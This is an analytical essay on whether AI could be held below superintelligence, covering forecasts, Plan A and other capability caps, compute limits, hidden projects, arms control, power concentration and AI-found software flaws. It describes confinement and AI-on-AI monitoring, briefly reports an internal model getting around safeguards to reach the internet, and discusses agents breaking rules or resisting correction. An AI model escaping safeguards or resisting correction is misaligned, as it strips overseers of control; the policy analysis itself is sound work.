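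Researchers used to expect a much longer gap. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. If AI reached that level at the end of 2027, those answers would imply only a 10% chance of superintelligence before 2030. The respondents answered long before AI wrote most of its developers' code, so current evidence should count for more. They also started from AI less capable than top-expert-dominating AI. Less capable AI has to improve more to become superintelligent, so their long gap conflicts less with today's forecasts than it seems to.

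### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have often expected advanced AI too early. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. More recently, METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools found that they slowed experienced developers down, contrary to the common belief that AI was already speeding up programmers. In its February 2026 update, METR judged that newer tools likely do speed them up.

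Over the past year, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecast. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, suggested that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". The AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace those researchers in about a year.

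The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts both later and earlier. Its 2025 scenario had AI taking over AI research in 2027. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later the whole group expected one in 2027. New evidence justified a revision, but one assessment moved the forecast by more than a year, so it could easily move again. Comparable data from OpenAI or Google would show whether the speed-up is peculiar to one company.

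## Could governments and companies hold AI at this level?

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. The United States and China could probably keep AI below superintelligence for several years, perhaps a decade, if they agreed on a limit and inspected each other's data centers. They haven't agreed on one, and the equipment for such inspections would take another year or two to develop. The leading companies have slowed their own development by only weeks.

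### Why stopping alone achieves little

If the leading AI company stopped developing more capable AI, its closest rival would soon take the lead. If the leader were four months ahead, even a permanent stop would halt progress at the frontier for only about four months, or somewhat longer if the rival had been learning from the leader's products. As Anthropic wrote in June 2026, one company can pause immediately, but this mainly changes who is in front.

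Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and it could verify this. In its view, a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks verifying a pause is harder than checking on missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips have many innocent uses. A company that secretly continued might also end up in the lead.

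These conditions let Anthropic carry on until someone builds a verification system. Scientific American noted that the call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares, so sceptics could see it as business strategy.

The criticism became much harsher on 18 November, when a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Two of the signatories, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, gave their reasons the same day in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark says the company's executives warn the public about extinction but tell investors that recursive self-improvement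 is a competitive advantage. Aguirre wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing it and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

Aguirre's demand partly answers the objection to stopping alone, since a law would bind everyone. But until the law passed, Anthropic would still be stopping alone. The signatories also disagree about what should happen instead. Constantin reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that they include Beff Jezos of the "e/acc" movement, which wants AI to develop faster. The statement is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they support a pause.

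Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended its strategy twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for the same staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

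In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, values the benefits of AI highly, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this was possible.

The hiring argument is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing risk reports. But a company could fall behind if it copied a rival's long pause, so I doubt that recruits' preferences would be enough to persuade it to pause. That is a good reason to want legislation, which Amodei also supports.

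### The limits companies have set themselves

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI should improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

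The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to finish. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half.

Even these figures overstate the delay, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If a new model made research 20% faster, two weeks without it would set research back by less than three days. The wait is more useful for testing a model before it helps build its successor than for slowing research.

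In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a stricter rule in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the best model shouldn't use it for frontier AI research at all, but everyone else should have access to it. Howard argues that the frontier then can't advance, by definition. But a rival could still advance it by using the model to build a better one, since the rule would apply to that rival only afterward. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself. He proposed the rule for a company that has the best model and says it wants a slowdown.

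OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe these as limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even if every company accepted this proposal, the intermediate period could still end, because the limits would allow some superintelligence.

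### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed proposal for holding AI below superintelligence is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is written as a story in which the American government makes good decisions while other countries act in their own interests.

The story begins in the late 2020s, when an American president realizes that the government can't slow AI down while racing China, and proposes joint regulation. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander gives two reasons why China might accept. Its leaders would also worry about social disruption and losing control, and China is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

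The two governments first take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of those two countries. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to the factories.

Next, the governments look for existing chips. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records help trace the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips. They move the chips they find to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.

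The auditors need to know that each data center is doing only what its operator has declared. One approach is to modify data centers so that they can run AI models but not train them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so restricting the connections between them makes training much harder. Engineers are still working on this, and *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, also suggests developing ways to audit a data center without revealing its owner's secrets.

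The cost is small by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

Once the inspections work, AI development continues under a capability ceiling. In the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. Existing companies still train and sell AI, but they publish their research, which lets dozens of others catch up. Each country also places data centers where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed.

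In the mid-2030s they stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, leaving it at top-expert-dominating AI. Developers don't have to be sure that these AIs are aligned, because people keep the AIs confined. The data centers' network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each AI and alert people to anything suspicious. Alexander accepts that these measures couldn't contain a superintelligence.

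The confined AIs then work on alignment, among many other problems. By around 2040 people trust them enough to give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments still set policy. The AIs build superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander writes that he made this last step quick only to keep the story moving, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

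According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe even under the plan, so the chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4% to 17%.

The schedule also looks worse than it did in July. Alexander estimated that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AI could well reach the level at which the pause is planned before anyone could verify a pause. In that case, governments would have to freeze development with crude checks and build better checks during the freeze.

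Unlike in the story, limits on AI might also have to start within one country. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that domestic regulation may be a good place to begin. An American limit would not need China's consent, but if it lasted too long, the US would lose the lead that makes a deal attractive to China.

### Two proposals that stop elsewhere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, wants to stop much sooner. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022) would have to keep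 the chips in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI, but the treaty would restrict research into better training methods.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* focuses on the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent at one task and doesn't act by itself. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would allow powerful tools like these, but would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are high in all three properties. He would also ban training runs above 10^27 operations, and running any AI at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agreed that it was safe to go further.

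| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement | Aguirre's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most capable AI allowed | Top-expert-dominating AI, until people can align something stronger | Roughly today's AI | Powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties |
| Main restriction | A ceiling that both countries raise together | A low limit on training, and limits on research | A higher limit on training and use, and strict liability |
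| Who does the alignment research | Mostly top-expert-dominating AIs | People, with help from existing AI | People, with better tools |

Only MIRI's agreement would keep AI at about its present level. Plan A would take AI to the upper edge of the intermediate period, while Aguirre's proposal would push companies back from agents toward tools. That push would be hard to enforce, because a short program can turn a general chatbot into an agent by feeding its answers back to it. Today's agents already have a good deal of all three properties, and businesses depend on them.

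MIRI's early halt is safer if AI becomes dangerous before it reaches the level of top human experts. Its main disadvantage is that people would have to solve alignment with much less help from AI, so the halt might have to last for decades. Small secret projects would also matter more, because one with 100,000 chips would be insignificant next to Plan A's data centers but could be the most advanced in the world if everyone else had stopped.

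Supporters of a long halt hope people would use the time to become wiser. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post proposed raising human intelligence by three standard deviations. A team member replied that most people would be very unlikely to adopt such technology even within 60 years. The team still regards Plan S, its name for a much longer shutdown, as a serious alternative that might be better than Plan A.

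### How long a compute limit would last

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure intelligence, so all three designs depend on controlling compute. But a limit on compute becomes weaker as software improves. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If this continued under a fixed limit, developers could after five years do

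3^5 = 243

times as much effective training as when the limit began. The estimate matters a great deal, as this table shows:

| Growth in software efficiency | Effective training after five years |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold a year (one estimate for small models) | 8 times as much |
| 2.5-fold a year (the same research, largest models) | 98 times |
| 3-fold a year | 243 times |
| 3-fold a year, then 2.8 times as fast | 4.8 million times |

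The last row uses the software speed-up implied by METR's findings at Anthropic, assuming software used to provide half of all progress. Five years at that pace would bring fourteen years' worth of gains. That pace is probably far too fast for a world with a compute limit, because many improvements help only when training runs keep growing, and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But AI is already speeding up software research, so the older estimates could be too low.

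Governments could lower the limit each year, but to cancel out a yearly tripling, they would have to cut Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations to about 4 × 10^24 after five years. About 250,000 H100s can reach the original limit in four months, and about 1,000 can reach the lower one in the same time. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually a university's computers might be enough to reach the limit. Alexander expects that a deal between governments that don't trust each other would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

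Plan A therefore tries to slow progress in algorithms and to improve AI mainly by adding chips. In the same discussion, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, suggests that governments instead cut the supply of chips and tolerate some progress in algorithms. This might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A gives the world more AI sooner, but it depends on governments' ability to restrain ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips.

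### Could a hidden project win?

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need over a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, although the same arithmetic seems to undermine Plan A. If China hid 1.5% of the world's chips, it would need a 67-fold gain in efficiency to match what all the world's chips can do now. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take less than four years.

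The main reason is that tripling efficiency has taken thousands of researchers with more chips for experiments every year. A hidden project would have few chips, and would need them both for experiments and for running its AI researchers. Spies would also find less to steal than they would today, because the open projects would advance mostly by adding chips.

In the version of the scenario with a hidden project, it has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. By the start of 2029 the rest of the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. The secret project's research compute is therefore about a two-hundredth of everyone else's. In the standard model of research, with the illustrative *λ* of 0.6 for duplicated work, a project with 1/200 of the research effort takes

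200^0.6 ≈ 24

times as long to make the same progress. An intelligence explosion that would take the open projects six months would take the hidden one twelve years. This is only a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate, but it shows how the answer could be more than a decade. It assumes that no ideas leak from outside. If *λ* were 0.4, the explosion would take about four years.

It would also be difficult for a secret project to stay hidden for so long. Half a million H100s use up to 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips need less power for the same work. In the scenario, the project is under a hydroelectric dam. The AI Futures Project expects better lie detectors and auditing technology to rule out hidden projects by 2040, but these would first have to be developed.

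Chips can clearly be hidden for a while. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump’s new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a report that American officials believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on restricted Nvidia chips. They thought the chips were in a data center in Inner Mongolia but weren't sure how DeepSeek had obtained them. This case is somewhat encouraging for inspectors, who would mainly need to know where the chips are, though we can learn little from it about chips that nobody has found.

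The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would have less than a 10% chance of both escaping detection and progressing fast enough, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A commenter objects that China might consider the deal a success simply because it slowed America down, and would then have little to lose by also cheating. I think this objection is fair, because even a 5% chance of world dominance could tempt a government if the only penalty for getting caught were the end of the deal.

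Algorithms are the other weak point. One critic of the plan expects researchers to find and publish a method for making AI superhuman on modest hardware. He would restrict the exchange of AI research, as the American government has restricted research on radar and nuclear weapons. Another commenter replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly. Public research lets outsiders notice a dangerous discovery, but it also gives ideas to hidden projects.

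In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that sudden breakthroughs of this kind, made with far less compute than the leading companies use, have been rare. That record is a weaker guide if AI does much of the research. The plan's writers had different intuitions about hidden projects, and in *Additional research for Plan A* they say they remain substantially uncertain. "Over a decade" therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for a project that depends on its own chips and ideas, but not a safe minimum.

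### What arms control suggests

The AI Futures Project also wants to finish within a decade or two because agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count. Anthropic's example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, eliminated a class of missiles and lasted from 1987 to 2019. It shows that rivals can accept inspectors at sensitive sites, though Anthropic notes that such inspection systems took decades to build.

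Under nuclear treaties, each side could keep enough weapons to deter the other, so a few hidden missiles would change very little. An AI agreement might lack this advantage, because a hidden AI project could matter far more if it could improve itself. Plan A therefore depends heavily on the claim that a small project would progress slowly.

Rapid economic growth would further strain a deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. Plan A handles this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor. This monitoring would be a larger task than inspecting data centers, since the countries would have to watch factories as well.

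Making the pause too long could also do harm. Alexander thinks delaying AI reduces the danger from AI itself but leaves people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other risks that AI might help prevent. Bostrom has modelled how long such a delay could last before its harms outweighed its benefits. If the deal broke down after dozens of companies had caught up, the new race would have many more competitors than today's.

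### Where things stand in December 2026

No American law limits how capable AI may become. Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor.

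The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to setting a capability ceiling. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and would place official evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

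State laws are further along but require less. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. His outline for such a law includes testing, outside evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement.

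American officials can act faster when they want to, imposing a limit on a leading company within days and without a new law. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts. The order restricted who could use the models but didn't stop Anthropic from training better ones.

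Talks between the United States and China have produced little that anyone could inspect. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump gave no details and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. In September the countries had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue and the channel are useful first steps, but Plan A would require the two countries to show each other their most valuable data centers.

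Britain has proposed a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", according to a November announcement by the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The announced outline would not limit capability or compute, though the independent checks could later help enforce such a limit.

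Chip controls are the strongest restriction in force. Since 19 November, American rules have required licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These controls slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to continue. They might make an enforced tie more attractive to China by keeping it behind. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation on safety.

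They also encourage smuggling. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Inspectors would later have to find every smuggled chip, and smugglers have good reason not to keep the sales records that Plan A would rely on to find them.

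## Would the world be safe while the period lasted?

Even if AI stopped improving and every agent did what its operator intended, the world would not be safe by default. There would be fewer incidents like the break-ins of 2026, but people could still order agents to attack computer systems, spy on a population or build a stronger successor. The danger would depend largely on who controls the agents and whether defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers use them.

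### Many people with obedient agents

One bleak argument is that solving alignment might only mean that people, rather than AIs, cause the catastrophe. The first AIs able to improve themselves will probably obey whoever runs them, because those people want power and because obedience is easier to build than good values. Nobody will use such an AI to stop everyone else from getting one. More and more people will therefore control self-improving AIs, until somebody orders one to hide, become more capable and seize power. Everyone has a reason to act early, because whoever strikes first probably wins.

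The premise about obedience is plausible. Companies want agents that do as customers ask, and an operator can correct an obedient agent's mistakes. But developers train agents to refuse some orders, such as requests to help with crimes, so agents aren't completely obedient to customers.

It is less clear that nobody would stop the others. The holder of the first such AI would have to sabotage rival projects, probably by hacking, and then watch for new ones for years. Sabotage could fail or start a nuclear war, and a company's executives might not dare to try it. Critics see a contradiction here, because if a later attacker could win by striking first and then suppress its rivals, the first holder could stop the others too. The argument can survive this objection in a narrower form, in which an attack would work but would kill so many people that only the least scrupulous holder would order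 it.

The weakest premise, at least during the intermediate period, is that an agent could improve itself in hiding. In the argument, it does so with secret robotic factories, perhaps underground or in space, which are far beyond the abilities of today's agents. A would-be dictator would also need chips. The AI Futures Project expects a hidden government project to need over a decade, and a private group would have far fewer chips than that project. The premise would become much stronger if somebody found a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware.

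If the premises do hold, the number of holders matters a great deal. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of successfully seizing power, independently of the rest. With *N* holders, the chance that somebody succeeds within *T* years is

1 − 0.999^(*N* × *T*).

| Holders | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 (as many as there are nuclear powers) | 2% | 9% | 36% |
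| 100 | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.1% is invented, and it might fall as the number of holders grew, because an attacker would face more opponents. If it fell in proportion to that number, extra holders would add no risk. Countries can deter each other because they usually know who attacked them and can hit back. Deterrence works less well against an anonymous group.

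Another reply is that everyone's agents would give them excellent advice, including warnings when an order was likely to end in disaster. This would help a leader who was about to start a war by mistake, but it wouldn't stop someone who had correctly judged that an attack would succeed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could increase the number of people who have capable agents fastest. A developer can't take back a model it has published, and users can train away its refusals without making it much less capable. A plateau would make this worse. If open models were a year behind the best ones when the best ones stopped improving, anyone could have a model as good as the best about a year later. Licensing large data centers would limit how many copies a person could run, but it wouldn't take the model away.

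### Power in a few hands

Restricting agents to a few trusted operators would make an attack by a lone fanatic less likely, but it would give those operators a lot of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Obedient agents could read a whole country's messages or run its propaganda without refusing, even if they weren't superintelligent.

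Misalignment is most dangerous before people learn how to prevent it, but abuse of power would remain possible as long as obedient agents existed, because good operators can change their minds or lose their positions to worse ones. Someone with a near-monopoly on such agents could use them to attack other countries or crush all opposition at home. A dictator might also hand so many decisions to the agents that nobody could take back control.

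Democracies could let only elected leaders use the most powerful agents, under strict rules. But a fully obedient agent would help a leader break those rules, like a police force loyal to the president instead of the law. Several rival powers might keep each other in check, although AI attacks, unlike nuclear strikes, can be covert and deniable.

A more radical solution is to build AI as a lasting public institution that doesn't follow any individual's intentions, somewhat like a constitutional court or a university with academic freedom. It would serve human welfare, respect people's rights and resist anyone who tried to take it over. Companies might still own it and profit from it, as they do with electricity systems in many countries. Supporters would aim for this from the start, because people who already had obedient AI might never give it up.

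An AI built to resist capture might also resist its developers' attempts to correct it. If they got its values slightly wrong, it could treat an attempt to fix them as a takeover. Today's agents sometimes find excuses for breaking rules they understand, so making them independent now would be reckless. More limited independence looks safer. Agents could follow instructions in ordinary work but refuse to help with a coup, while people kept the ability to retrain them and switch them off. Several institutions would have to approve any change to those refusals, because otherwise the developer could remove them.

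### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose influence through ordinary competition. A company that lets agents make decisions can act faster than one that waits for human approval. Anthropic already has Claude review code, because people couldn't keep up. Each step may be sensible, and every agent may be following somebody's instructions, but the result could be an economy that no person understands well enough to direct.

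This could continue long after AI stopped improving, because businesses may take decades to reorganize around a new technology. A two-year period might not change much, but a twenty-year period could leave people only nominally in charge.

Whether the period brought mass unemployment would depend on where AI capability stopped. Today's agents still need a lot of human help, whereas top-expert-dominating AI could automate almost all remote jobs. A capability ceiling at that level, as in Plan A, would not protect those jobs. Workers whom nobody needs can't exert pressure by striking, and governments that rely on income tax would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Angry voters might demand stricter limits on AI, which would lengthen the period, but a government short of money might loosen the limits to make the economy grow.

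### Software security as a test

Finding a weakness in software has become much faster than fixing it. Project Glasswing gives selected companies and open-source developers access to the AI model Mythos so that they can find flaws before attackers have similar models. About 50 partners found the project's first ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious.

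Experts, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, so the May count was early, but the share of flaws fixed hasn't improved since. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or 12%. In May, it knew of fixes for 14% of the serious flaws it had reported.

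Checking the findings is also slow. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers do the checking themselves, but this evidently moves the work to volunteers without eliminating it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

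Outsiders disagree about how badly the project is going. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. That figure covers only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, so 629 is probably closer to the true number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software privately, so outsiders can't count those fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data "fishy" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details.

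Companies can patch their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Patching is slow mostly for software that depends on volunteers.

### Would attackers gain only for a time?

A backlog of known flaws can be a temporary shock or a permanent condition. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models both. AI quickly finds the flaws that have built up over the years, while programmers keep adding new ones. If AI found all the old flaws at once and every new one immediately, the time needed to clear the backlog would be

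old flaws / (fixes per year − new flaws per year).

With 10,000 old flaws, 3,000 fixes a year and 1,000 new flaws a year, clearing the backlog would take five years. If agents doubled the number of fixes, it would take two. But if a large increase in AI-written code raised the number of new flaws to 4,000 a year and fixes stayed at 3,000, the backlog would grow by 1,000 a year.

Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through a network in which a few systems have many connections. When AI found flaws eight times as fast, doubling the capacity to fix them reduced the risk more than weakening the connections by 60%, and doing both reduced it most. Faghani didn't fit the model to real companies, so the results are only a rough guide to priorities.

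The attackers' speed matters too. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of attacks stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the patching of them. In a simplified version that leaves out discovery, one attacker begins exploiting a flaw, attacker activity grows at a rate *g* per day, and developers patch at a rate *μ* per day. The expected total, in attacker-days, is

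1 / (*μ* − *g*)

as long as *μ* is larger. If a patch takes two weeks on average, *μ* is 1/14 and the total is 14 when activity doesn't grow. It is 47 when activity grows by 5% a day and 700 when it grows by 7%. A slightly faster attacker can therefore do far more damage. Agents also help attackers start sooner, because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) explains.

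So far there has been no disaster. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Epoch AI notes the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its release didn't cause a catastrophe. This evidence is mildly reassuring, but attackers have no reason to publish the flaws they find themselves. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was making attacks faster and larger, but that its effect on how often they happened was unknown.

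Attackers also don't always have the advantage when both sides use AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents attacked and defended computer systems at the same time. When the defenders had to keep their systems running, the two sides did about equally well. Real defenders often have a harder job. For example, a hospital can't install an untested patch on equipment its patients need.

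Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that may be tumultuous. A plateau in capability would help defenders. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, so each stronger model may create a new backlog of flaws to fix. If models stopped improving, defenders could eventually fix what models of that level can find, provided they fixed flaws faster than programmers added them. The attackers' advantage in software is therefore probably temporary for well-run companies, but it could last for neglected systems. Biology is more worrying, because nobody can patch the human body against a new disease in two weeks.

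### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A race to superintelligence could also lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to prevent such a race through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, physically attack data centers. Knowing this, no country would try.

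A government would have reason to sabotage a rival's work on superintelligence even if AI were aligned, because it would fear a superintelligence that obeyed the rival as well as one that was out of control.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) criticizes the plan. All three are researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, and Mazarr restates the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure how far the other had got, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat of attack might not deter either country, since a country that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Worst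 of all, each side would be watching for a danger it couldn't clearly recognize, and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers. They think agreed steps of escalation, constant talks and inspections would make such a race less volatile. They also argue that sabotage is feasible, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and other countries could block the supply of chips for months or years. To supply the missing threshold, they would treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They add that a vague threat can work too. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

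The red line is clear in principle, but a foreign spy might struggle to tell whether AI was doing 90% of a company's research or all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the move from autonomous research to superintelligence to take months to years, which would leave time to act. But in many of Forethought's simulations, years of progress happen in the first few months. The threat of sabotage might still make governments more willing to accept inspections, which would do more for stability than the sabotage itself.

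Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise emphasizes resilience over winning the race or slowing it down. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which gives anyone total dominance. He accepts that a single clear threshold would make the situation more dangerous.

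Part of this plan conflicts with efforts to limit AI. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing data centers to protect them, but inspectors can't enforce a capability ceiling on data centers they can't find. Protecting hospitals, water supplies and power grids doesn't have this drawback and would be worthwhile whether or not the countries reached a deal.

### Agents that help keep the peace

Aligned agents could also make the period safer. Mythos Preview has already helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Agents could do similar work for organizations that can't afford a security team.

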